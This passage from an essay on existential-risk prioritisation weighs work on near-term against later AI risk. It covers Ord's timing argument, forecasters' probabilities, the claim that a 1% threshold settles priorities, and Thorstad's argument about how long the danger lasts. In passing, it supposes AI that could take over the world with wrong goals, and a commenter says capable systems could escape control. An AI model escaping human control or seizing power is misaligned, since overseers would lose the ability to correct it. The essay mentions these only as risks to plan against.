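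Cotton-Barratt gives a psychological reason why early dangers might still get too little attention. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spent 20 years preparing for it will look foolish in 99% of cases, even if the preparation was a good bet. Anyone who prepares for a 0.47% risk before 2031 will very likely look foolish for the same reason.

### Work that has to start early

Preparing for a later danger can also be urgent, because some kinds of work take years to pay off. Ord's 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* identifies which kinds. His main argument for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that a researcher who spends ten years making one type of AI safer may discover that it was the wrong type, or that commercial researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research on a specific danger could easily be worth less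 than a tenth as much now as later.

Other work is more valuable when it starts early. Correcting a movement's direction, acquiring skills and gaining political influence all help more the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting people might eventually produce a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, and hiring more people at the end can't make up for the missing years. Ord was least sure of this last reason for starting early, since the business examples he knew involved delays of only a couple of years.

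He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly building capacity and choosing a direction, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He based this advice on a survey that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so the case for delaying that research is much weaker now.

In his more recent essay *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues for planning around a wide range of dates. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years away. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, spreads his probability over several US presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those odds, a plan that fits only the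 most likely term would fail in almost two thirds of cases.

Slow projects can keep most of their value even if transformative AI might arrive before they produce results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from the first plan to having a real effect on readers. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once they account for AI's arrival.

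For the same reason, long-term plans should not depend too closely on present conditions. By 2035 the leading AI companies, the main chip suppliers and the American president may all be different. A slow project does best if it produces something useful in many possible futures, such as trained people or a new research field.

Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for AI that arrives soon, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting the longer run. He repeated this view in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He agreed that preparing for early AI is more concrete and more neglected, and addresses the time when society is least prepared, but he rejected advice that everyone work only on projects that produce results soon. His position seems right for a large funder, which can support both kinds of work. An individual usually has to choose, and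 the choice may depend more on which kind they would be good at.

### Whether the exact probability matters above 1%

Some people think this arithmetic is unnecessary. They argue that if AI has more than about a 1% chance of causing extinction, it is the most important existential risk, because no other risk reaches 1%. On this view, people should do the same things whether the chance is 3% or 30%.

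The claim that only AI exceeds 1% holds for some time horizons and definitions of disaster but not for others. No group in the first table gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2030. For 2100, the AI specialists put the chance at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Every group of forecasters in the tournament puts the chance of nuclear extinction below 1%, but their estimates for nuclear catastrophe by 2100 range from 4% to 8%. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 3%.

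A bigger objection is that the choice still depends on tractability, or how much of a risk the money can remove. In the previous section's example, if the AI project removes a twentieth of the AI risk, the pandemic project is the better choice until the AI risk passes about 17%. That is well above the supposed threshold, so the exact size of the AI risk can matter a great deal.

Precision matters less when one project is far better than the other. If the pandemic project reduced risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the AI project would be the better choice whether the AI risk was 1% or 10%. A planner therefore needs to know how much each project achieves before deciding how precise the probabilities have to be.

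In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, defined as one causing at least 10 million deaths. The experts' median estimate was 5%, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. The survey's 151 participants, who included superforecasters, also judged six policies. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* reports that crisis communication networks and reviews of the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch scored highest for their potential to reduce the risk. Governments could begin either policy within a few years, which suits a danger that exists today.

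The tournament's participants didn't follow a 1% rule when they set priorities. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked them how they would allocate an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share in almost every case, although the superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 well below 1%. The exception was that, after the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

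Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total but saw AI as underfunded given what others already spent. If so, they were considering the effect of the next dollar as well as which risk was larger. But nobody asked them how much risk they expected the money to remove, so their allocations are opinions about priorities, unsupported by estimates of results.

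### How long the danger lasts

Preventing any one catastrophe is less valuable if the risk of others remains high. The philosopher David Thorstad developed this argument, which appeared in the previous section.

In the simplest version of his argument, every century has the same value and the same risk. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect the equivalent of four more centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. At 2% per century, humanity can expect 49 more centuries, and halving this century's risk raises that to 49.5. Both reductions add half a century, but the first removes ten percentage points of risk and the second removes one, so each point removed is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2%.

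Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, recalculates a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. The original estimate assumed that $250 billion would lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by a relative 1% in every century. Under its most favourable model, each year of life saved cost between 13 cents and $5. If the risk from all causes is 20% per century, the cost becomes $50 to $200. If the money lowers the risk only in the present century, which Thorstad considers more realistic, it becomes $250 to $1,000. He compares this with about $100 for the best global health charities.

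The argument helps choose between the near project and the later one only if the effects of one last longer. In a comment on *Summary*, titotal calculates that permanently halving a risk of 20% per century raises humanity's expected future from four centuries to nine. That gain is ten times the gain from halving the risk for just one century. An emergency measure that expires in 2030 and an institution that still reduces risk in 2130 can look equally good in a forecast that ends in 2050.

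The main reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be brief. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and only 0.1% in every century after that. Humanity can then expect 800 more centuries, and halving this century's risk adds 100, which is 200 times as many as it would add if the risk stayed at 20%. Thorstad accepts that such a drop would make preventing extinction enormously valuable, but doubts that it will happen. He considers whether the risk might fall because humanity grows wiser, richer societies spend more on safety or people settle other planets, and finds none of these arguments convincing.

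Several readers of *Summary* thought it had left out the best reason to expect a drop in risk. One objected that most people who expect the danger to be brief do so because of AGI, which Thorstad's paper on the subject sets aside in a footnote. Another argued that a civilisation with mature technology could build defences against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. titotal considered it wishful thinking to expect AI to remove nearly all risk permanently. A software engineer who works on AI added that systems more capable than people could escape control in any century, so AI might keep the risk high.

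Nobody can settle now whether the danger will be brief, but even a small chance that it will be has a large effect on the expected value of reducing risk now. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of this, and otherwise expects a 20% risk every century forever, should value halving this century's risk at about 10.5 centuries, 21 times as much as if the danger were certain to last. Almost all of this value depends on the assumption that later centuries will be as populous as this one. Thorstad cites demographers who project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates settle well below replacement.

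That projection also affects the choice between soon and later. If the population is going to shrink, a larger share of the people who will ever live are alive now or will be born soon, and an extinction in 2029 would end or prevent more lives than one in 2049, both in number and as a share of all future lives. The difference is modest, however. At roughly 130 million births a year, about 2.6 billion people would be born in those 20 years, or around a tenth of the projected total, while the later project in the worked example removed 2.5 times as much risk.
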